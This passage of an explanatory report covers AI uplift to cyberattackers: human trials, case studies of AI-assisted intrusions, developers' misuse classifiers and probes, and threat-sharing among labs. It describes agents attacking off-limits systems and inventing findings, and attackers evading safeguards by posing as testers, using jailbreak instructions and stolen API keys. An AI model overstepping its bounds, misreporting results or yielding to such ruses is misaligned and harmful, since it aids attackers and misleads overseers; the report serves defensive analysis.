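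These figures are weak evidence that AI helps novices most. If there were as many novices as technical participants, each of the four groups had about 39 people, similar to the groups in the worked example. The margin of error would then be roughly 18 points for the 18-point gain and about 25 points for the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. This comparison could also be biased despite random assignment, because AI may change who finishes.

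Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested models with their safeguards working, so it understates what someone could do with a stolen copy.

In a newer experiment, AI made a much larger difference. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network and earned points for each confirmed weakness according to its severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

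| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, that many wins would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 trials. Pairing people of similar experience and giving credit for partial progress helped this small trial produce a clear result. The size of the gain is still uncertain. By the simple formula above, the 50-point difference in reaching the internal network has an interval of about 24 to 76 points.

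The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the group with AI missed, 11 of them serious. Yu and colleagues noticed that people using the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network, which may explain why they missed the same weaknesses.

The newer trial shows that a capable agent can make a large difference to people who already know something about hacking. But the contrast with the RAND result does not show how much AI improved in a year, because the two teams used different targets and scoring. Yu's participants also had an agent that could run commands itself, and they were not beginners, since all 40 broke into the outer part of the network.

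### Professionals, students and one novice

Other studies compare people with agents or observe people who already have AI, so they don't directly measure how much AI helps attackers. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall, and nine of its 11 reports were valid.

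Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, combined several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. The sample was too small for useful statistical tests, and the university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study is good evidence that an agent could already do much of a professional's work in 2025, but not that it could do so against an active defence.

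*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) observed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest. Many handed it more and more of the work. Their own poor instructions often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The best of 12 agent set-ups would have placed second in the contest for $96 in model use, although picking the best one afterwards overstates how well the agents perform. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the participants would have done worse without the AI.

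IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a much larger contest, in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, and less skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of the tentative pattern in RAND's figures. However, teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed from those that didn't.

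The smallest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one undergraduate for almost a year. The student, who had no experience of penetration testing, used an AI agent on contest puzzles and found that it gave useful structure and guidance. The student was also one of the two authors and had about six years of technical work experience. The comparison group was 29 people who reported their own results from an earlier contest. Schachner and Wachter rightly ran no significance tests, because one person's progress cannot establish an average effect. They began in late 2024, with tools that are now old. The study can help researchers choose what to measure in a trial, such as how quickly a beginner abandons a bad idea, but it cannot show how much AI helps novices in general.

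### Phishing

Measuring how much AI helps an attacker trick an employee requires different evidence of success, because the outcome depends on the victim. In 2024, Meta's researchers had another language model play the victim instead of a person. This made the test easy to repeat, but a simulated victim may not behave like a tired, busy employee.

Researchers have since asked real people to judge AI-written messages. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of targeted phishing messages and chose to open the link in 36.9 per cent of cases. On a 100-point scale of convincingness, the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised (interval 4.1 to 11.1). AI wrote all the messages, so the ratings don't show whether a human fraudster would have done worse. People may also behave differently in a survey than in their own inbox.

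*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails with real phishing samples, each judged by a different group. The AI emails averaged 4.17 for realism and the real ones 3.77. But the AI had used targets' public social media posts to personalise its emails, so the difference may be due to the research about the target rather than the writing. A better trial would have people write targeted messages with and without AI, given the same information and the same amount of time, and send them to staff who had agreed to occasional phishing drills. It should also count how many messages each writer produced, since a model that writes only as well as a person could still let one fraudster target thousands of people individually.

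### Why trials are scarce and age quickly

Biology has had more trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight studies of chemical or biological uplift with human participants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven large developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial by July 2025. Its trial was on acquiring bioweapons and had groups of eight to ten people.

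One reason is that cyber researchers, unlike biologists, can test an agent directly on a simulated network, which is cheaper than a study with human participants. AISI's runs on Zero Energy cost at most a few hundred dollars each. Lin and colleagues paid $2,000 per participant. At that rate, the 300 people needed to detect the doubling in the earlier example would cost $600,000 in fees alone.

Some trials may also go unpublished. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies in various fields. The experts did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, so developers may well have more unpublished results than this sample suggests.

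The trials that do appear can be out of date by then. RAND published its trial in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, using two publicly available models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. These included challenges that almost no participant in the RAND trial had solved in eight hours. The researchers gave the agent no meaningful security advice and mostly intervened only when a program hung. One model benefited from progress another had left on a target, so not every result was independent. Even so, the RAND trial's main finding, that novices could not complete the harder attacks, was out of date before it was published.

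The models can also change during a trial. If a developer updates a chatbot halfway through, early and late participants use different tools, and the average result doesn't accurately measure the effect of either. Paskov and colleagues recommend fixed model versions, along with shared tasks and agreed rules for control groups, so that researchers can compare results across trials. Fixing the version keeps the tool the same throughout a trial, but that version still becomes obsolete as quickly as any other.

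Control groups are changing too. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that from 2023 the logs of a security training platform showed measurable changes in how participants worked. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on testing people and AI together, cites a METR survey in which 30 to 50 per cent of software developers said they had withheld some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. People who have learned to hack with AI may do worse without it than people who never had it, so a trial that takes it away from them could overstate how much AI helps.

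The essay proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. This suits a developer deciding whether to release a new model, and it doesn't require participants who never use AI. But like a threshold based on the best existing tool, it can miss a series of small gains. Running the same tasks with an old, fixed model every year or so would help show their total.

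### When the model can do the whole task

Sperisen and colleagues' result raises the question of whether human trials are still worth running. If an agent completes an attack from a one-line request, a novice only needs to type that request, so the agent's success rate is a reasonable estimate of the novice's. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so a person could not have raised its success rate. People can even hinder a model, as they did in Tang's contest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), models working alone also often did better than novices using them.

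Chess followed a similar course. *Cyborg evals* says that for a few years after computers overtook the best players, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the human added nothing. If hacking goes the same way, a trial with people will be a slow and expensive way to measure the model's ability.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, by contrast, criticise the field's focus on what AI can do alone. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people using the strongest cyber models on real systems still needed considerable expertise to direct them and check their findings. Yu and colleagues similarly found that 13 of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, while the agent alone did not, despite its high score. The people stepped in 1,131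 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent had only one run. Even with the same 65 per cent chance of success as the people using it, the agent would fail 35 per cent of the time. Twenty runs of the agent would have cost far less than recruiting twenty more people and would have shown whether the people added anything. The model was also a "Flash" version, so a stronger one might have needed less direction.

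The case against more trials with novices attacking undefended systems is convincing. Tests of the agent alone already give a good estimate of what it can do for novices, as long as safeguards are off both in the tests and when novices use it. When safeguards are on, developers still need to watch people use the product, because a determined person may rephrase a refused request or give up, and an automated test may not respond the same way.

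The case for trials is stronger when experts are involved or someone is defending the network. An expert may know which server matters, or notice that the agent's activity is likely to be detected. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, which could make such knowledge more valuable. A useful trial would compare experts alone, experts with the agent, and repeated runs of the agent alone, all against a staffed security team. If experts with the agent did no better than the agent alone, developers could rely on the cheaper agent-only tests until the defences changed.

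## Detecting misuse and learning from real attacks

Besides trials, which show what people could do with a model, developers have records of what their customers actually do with it. A few of those customers are attackers. A developer that finds them can interrupt their attacks, and if it publishes what it learns, everyone else can see how criminals and spies use AI in practice.

### How a developer notices an attacker

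Suppose an extortionist tries to use a coding agent to attack a water utility's network. The model may refuse, because developers train their models to decline plainly harmful requests, such as a request to write ransomware. But the model's only evidence is the conversation, and the utility's own engineer might make many of the same requests.

Developers run classifiers, separate models that score what the user sends and what the main model produces. If a score passes a set limit, the system blocks the reply or queues the session for review. Checking the output matters because a vague, innocent-sounding instruction can still produce a working attack tool.

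A probe is a check on a model's internal activity. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers tend to accompany particular subjects, such as malware. Researchers can train a simple formula to recognise such a pattern. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe requires little extra computation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques that its most dangerous users favour.

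Some attacks become obvious only when a developer looks at all of an account's prompts together. One question about a known flaw is ordinary. But Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), Google's team for tracking hackers, reports in the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that a hacking group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

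Human investigators then read the records, work out who owns the systems under attack, and look for links to other accounts or known groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) connects one operator to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard because the operator's methods and targets matched public reporting on that group. If the investigators confirm an attack, the developer bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers, and warns victims and the authorities. It may also share its findings with other firms. Victims need the warning quickly because an intruder who loses access to the model may still have their passwords.

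### A hundred attackers in a million sessions

Attackers are rare among a developer's users, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 0.5 per cent of honest sessions. It then raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms, and
999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

The detector catches 95 of every 100 attackers and misses five, but fewer than 2 per cent of the users it flags are attackers. A manager who hears only the detection rate may wrongly assume that a flagged user is almost certainly guilty.

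A higher detection rate would barely change this. Even if the detector caught all 100 attackers, the chance that an alarm was real would still be just under 2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one honest session in 10,000. It can do this by raising the score at which the system flags a session, but then more attackers get through. A detection rate is therefore hard to judge without the false-alarm rate. Similarly, OpenAI's figure for the harmful cyber requests that GPT-6 Astra refused is hard to judge without the share of honest requests it refused.

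Developers can reduce false alarms by checking in stages. Suppose a second, slower check keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and only 2 per cent of the false ones. About 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. At ten minutes per alarm, human investigators would need about 31 hours to review these, compared with 850 for the original alarms, but 14 attackers would go undetected instead of five. The second check has to use different evidence from the first. If both flag the word "exploit", the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

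The false alarms don't fall evenly on honest users either. Suppose 10,000 of the million sessions are legitimate security work, and the detector flags 40 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of all other honest sessions. Its average false-alarm rate would still be 0.5 per cent, but security workers would set off four in five of the false alarms. If each session carries the same independent risk, a security worker with ten sessions a month has a 99 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in that month. A developer that banned people at the first alarm would soon lose nearly all of these users, who are also the people most likely to find and repair flaws.

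Counting alarms per account solves only part of this. Most customers would almost never set off two alarms in ten sessions, but the security worker would do so 95 per cent of the time. To tell that person from an attacker, an investigator needs to know whether the system's owner gave permission, and whether the work ended in a report or a stolen database. It makes sense for a developer to block a single request on weak evidence but to ban an account only after a person has reviewed it. Guru and colleagues describe a similar division at Anthropic. Its most capable models block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, as it happens, while work common to attackers and defenders goes through a programme that verifies defenders.

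### The first cases

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scouted for targets, collected passwords, broke into networks, and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect this kind of activity.

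The same report described a person who sold AI-written ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written the difficult parts alone. Meserole cited both kinds of crime to Congress as evidence that relatively unsophisticated criminals can profit from AI.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, attacked about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its operators posed as security testers and connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools so that the agent could run commands itself. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

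That percentage measures the amount of work, not skill or control. A thousand routine scans make up more of the work than one decision about which ministry to attack, but the decision may matter more. The agent also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Google's early reports were mostly about malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malicious programs that queried a language model while running, for example to rewrite their own code. Some were only experiments, but a Russian state group had used one against Ukraine.

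The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 described another such program, HONESTCUE, but mainly found that AI made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. It also examined Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model. Xanthorox actually ran on commercial models, so their developers could block its access.

### The cases of 2026

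In May, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google's warning to the vendor may have prevented the attack.

GTIG did not think the group had used Gemini, Google's own model, so it had no record of the prompts. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and fuzzers are not, but a careful human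 reviewer could have spotted it too.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another criminal, who broke into a company's cloud account and, in under six hours, used a coding chatbot and prewritten instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords and other credentials. The AI agents fixed errors by themselves, and the campaign collected thousands of credentials. CyberInsider adds that Google's researchers considered the campaign significant for its speed and the agents' independence rather than its techniques, which were old.

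Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table gives the four most detailed cyber operations.

| Attackers | What AI did | Targets | What the attackers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, ran commands inside networks | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; drone technology; over 300,000 identity records |
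| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Software firms, an airline, an energy company and others | Data on about 200 customers of one software firm; over a terabyte from another victim |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched security products for flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's systems |
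| One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write an exploit, scouted targets, built a search tool for stolen data | 42 organisations linked to European politics | Access to at least 14; about 140,000 records from one platform, some with political opinions |

Anthropic disrupted each operation, but only after considerable damage. The Russian group's agents also monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Many products identify malware by comparing it with known samples, so a new detection rule may now slow an attacker only briefly. Anthropic says attackers can get around new rules this quickly "at least in theory". Defenders therefore have good reason to look for suspicious behaviour as well, such as an employee's account that suddenly exports every mailbox.

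The most automated case appeared in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. It compared widely used software before and after each patch to find the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and used it, with no human involved in the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-linked groups and criminals are increasingly adopting such systems.

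People still built exploit_agent and gave it access to models. It also left plenty of traces, which gives a company that watches its network a chance to catch it. This may not have been the kind of advanced attack that the NCSC had thought unlikely before 2027, because exploit_agent worked from published patches, and installing the patch in time would have protected a website from that exploit.

### Whether to believe the reports

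Outsiders can check little of this. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media repeat the company's unverifiable claims without questioning them. Security researchers had already criticized the November 2025 report for naming no victims and giving no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same attackers. Anthropic also corrected its announcement of the attack, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

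Anthropic has answered the first objection partly by publishing more. It had always shared some evidence privately with authorities and partners, but in its September 2026 report it published indicators for several operations. The report also includes samples of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Some outside evidence also supports the report. In July, Microsoft had published its own account of the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi.

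Anthropic itself now qualifies claims of autonomy. It accepts that people still choose the targets, decide how to make money and review the results, and that they directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Investigators can use indicators of compromise to confirm that an attack happened, but not to determine how much of it AI carried out. Anthropic can read what its model did, but it doesn't see everything the attackers did with other tools, and it may not know what happened to the victims. Google's incident responders can examine a victim's machines and sometimes an attacker's server, but they may have to guess which model was involved. Combining a developer's records with an investigation of the victim's network would provide much stronger evidence. A developer could also let an independent investigator read the records of a few cases under a confidentiality agreement,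 to test its estimate of AI's share of the attack without exposing victims.

### How typical the cases are

Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent had used AI to develop malware and 65 per cent to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and either did the later steps without it or never reached them.

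Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. However, they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic devised the score, and other companies have not tested it on their users.

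In the study, GTG-1002 received the highest possible score, 100, but used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. A system that looked for users with an unusually wide range of techniques would have missed it. The group stood out because its agent chained many stages of an attack together and decided what to do next. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect that pattern.

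### New abilities and old attacks done faster

Anthropic concluded that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. They also exploited some previously unknown flaws, including one in the website software WordPress that the hacktivist used against at least four sites, but skilled attackers have always found new flaws of familiar kinds.

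Attacks have changed more in their speed and in how much work one person can do. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The hacktivist handled 42 targets alone and built a search tool that would once have taken a team of programmers. This is strong evidence that AI reduces the labour an attack needs, and it fits the earlier calculation in which cheaper labour made a small utility worth attacking.

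Anthropic goes further and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop summarised this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The cases support this claim less well. At least one of the Chinese students had worked for a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian group probably had a state's resources. The hacktivist's results are the best evidence for the claim, but nobody outside the investigation knows how skilled the hacktivist already was. The ransomware seller from 2025 remains a clearer example of someone who used AI to do what they otherwise couldn't.

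Systems like exploit_agent come closest to a new ability because they carry out a whole attack without a person, but they automate what skilled teams already did by hand. As of September, according to CyberInsider, Google had seen no attacker use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. The method Otto describes does not contradict this, because it exploits flaws that vendors have already patched.

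Google recorded 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026. The rise is consistent with attackers using AI to find more flaws, but one month is a small sample, and the count doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people. AI also produces many useless exploits. After vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

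None of these cases involved the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. Its safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had too little access to the models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The cases show what attackers achieved with weaker models, so they are a poor guide to what someone could do with a model like the ones that took over Zero Energy.

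### Attacks that developers cannot see

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer cannot monitor their prompts or ban their account. Other people learn of the misuse only if they find the attacker's server or malware. Google found such evidence in a campaign against American medical facilities, in which a China-linked group ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into. That group might never have appeared in a developer's threat report. exploit_agent used both frontier models and locally hosted ones, so even a frontier developer with complete records would have seen only part of the operation.

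Published cases therefore overrepresent closed models, and this bias may grow because open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks. If stricter monitoring drives attackers to open-weight models, a developer will ban fewer accounts even if the number of attacks stays the same. Bans can also rise simply because detection has improved, so changes in their number are weak evidence of whether attacks are becoming more or less common.

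Attackers can hide on closed models too, by using stolen access. Companies that pay for access to a model use an API key, a secret code that identifies their software. An attacker who steals a key appears in the developer's records as that customer. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Banning the account stops the attacker but may also shut down the victim's business. Customers can help by replacing exposed keys quickly and checking for use they can't explain.

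Incident responders can fill some of these gaps. Google found an exposed server running a scouting system called Recon, with files of agent instructions, notes on vulnerability research and a dashboard that could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Such files can reveal that an attacker used AI even if the model ran on the attacker's own machines. A victim that restores its systems without first saving copies of them may destroy that evidence.

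## Sharing threats between developers

A developer that bans an extortionist has the attacker's prompts, network addresses and payment details, and may know how the attacker got past the model's safeguards. Other developers don't have this information, so the attacker can open an account with one of them the same day and continue the extortion.

Suppose a gang uses six developers' models in turn, moving on each time a developer bans it. If every developer takes three weeks to notice the gang, it has access for 18 weeks. If the first developer's warning lets the other five recognise the gang at once, the gang has access for only three weeks. If the warning works half the time, the gang has access for ten and a half weeks on average.

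A warning can also help a developer whose model the gang has never tried to misuse. Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a jailbreak, which is wording or a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, may work on several models. A developer that hears of a jailbreak from a competitor can test its own model that day and start fixing any weakness before criminals try to exploit it.

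### The agreement of March 2025

The large Western developers exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers unique to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope. The Forum had also tried a simpler method, briefing members' researchers on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports.

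Members may share information in three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical traces |
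| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Offensive cyber ability, help with chemical or biological weapons, model autonomy |

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published on 12 May, lists nine permitted uses:

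| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for instance with synthetic examples |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and exercises in which testers attack the model |
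| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

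A company may therefore use a competitor's jailbreak to repair its own model, but not to win over the competitor's customers. Other uses are harder to classify. Examples of attack code can teach a model what to refuse, but they might also make it better at writing code, which is commercially valuable. The Forum's announcements describe no audit of how recipients use the information and no penalty for breaking the rules.

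Only Forum members may take part in the exchange. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Secrecy also matters for safety, because criminals could use a jailbreak that developers have not yet fixed.

The Frontier Model Forum has said little about what its members have shared. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on dual-use prompts. The May brief says shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across the companies, but doesn't name any. Neither document gives an example of a member warning others about a particular group of attackers, so there is better public evidence that members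 share jailbreaks than that they warn each other about an extortionist who moves from one company's model to another's.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuous, voluntary exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

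If a developer learns that criminals have found a new jailbreak but haven't yet harmed anyone, it can share the jailbreak with its competitors. If the criminals then use it to shut down a water treatment plant, the developer may also have to report the attack to a government, and its engineers have to cut off the criminals' access. Reporting alone doesn't do this, so the Forum advises companies and institutions to build up their capacity to respond alongside any duty to report.

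The Forum also warns against rules under which telling a competitor about a near miss automatically triggers a report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That is plausible, since lawyers who fear a penalty will advise silence. The argument also suits companies that prefer voluntary arrangements. A government could deal with the problem by basing the duty to report on the event itself, so that warning competitors doesn't change a company's legal position. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to slides with the same title that it presented at a US government workshop in May.

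### One finding, from discovery to action

Suppose Company A discovers that a criminal group has used its coding agent to break into a water utility. The group falsely claimed to have permission to test the utility's security and pasted in a long set of instructions that made the agent stop asking questions. Company A wants to warn Company B, another member.

Company A first has to categorize the finding. The instructions are a jailbreak, which clearly belongs with vulnerabilities. If the agent crossed from the office network into the control systems on its own, that may be a capability of concern. The group's identity is harder to place, because the agreement defines threats as attacks on frontier models, and the victim here was a utility. Company A could argue that the group manipulated the model by lying to it. That argument would be much weaker if the group had only paid for an account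 and asked ordinary dual-use questions, although Company B would want the warning just as much. Many of the cases in Anthropic's and Google's threat reports involve attacks on third parties, so the Forum should state whether the agreement covers such attacks.

Next, Company A checks the permitted uses. Under monitoring and detection, Company B may search its own records for the group, and under safeguards, it may train a classifier to recognise the instructions. It may not use the file to work out which utilities buy from Company A.

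The file also contains personal data. The group's prompts include names and passwords from the utility's stolen email. Company A removes these, along with the utility's name, because Company B needs none of them. The group's own email addresses and payment details are also personal data, but Company B needs details like these to find the group, so Company A keeps only those that help identify the attackers.

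Company A then sends the file through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum's brief warns that information without context is of little use, and that a warning may not reach anyone who can use it unless someone is responsible for receiving it. Company A therefore addresses the file to Company B's investigators and adds the dates on which the group used each network address, how certain Company A is of the link, and what action it has already taken.

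Company B finds 200 accounts that have used one of the addresses, because the address belongs to a commercial privacy service. Only four belong to the group, so if Company B banned all 200, 98 per cent of those banned would be honest customers. Company B therefore searches for the unusual instructions as well, which narrows the list to five accounts. An investigator reads the records and bans four. Company B also tests the instructions on its own model and finds that they partly work. It tells Company A about two new addresses the group has used, so that Company A can search again.

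The group still has the utility's passwords, and none of this warns the utility. Company A has to do that directly, or through the authorities or a body that serves the water industry.

### What the law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, for instance by fixing prices or limiting output. Warning a competitor about an extortionist does neither, and in 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing about cyber threats. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers call their counterparts at other companies. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and getting formal advice from them often takes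 months. The article's writers work with an institute that drafted a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have a stake in showing that the problem is serious, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also called for government action on it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) provides the strongest legal protection. (A federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has the same initials.) The Act shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. The companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

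In the example, the Act would most clearly cover the network addresses the group used to attack the utility. Whether it covers a jailbreak is less certain. According to Just Security, the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that one could make a good case that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though Daniel would like Congress to update them. A developer that relies on this argument without a court decision to support it still takes some risk.

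The Act may also lapse. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would fund the government to 19 March and extend the Act again.

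Members of both parties support a longer renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul has blocked it as chair of the responsible committee. He demands an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to take over the committee next year.

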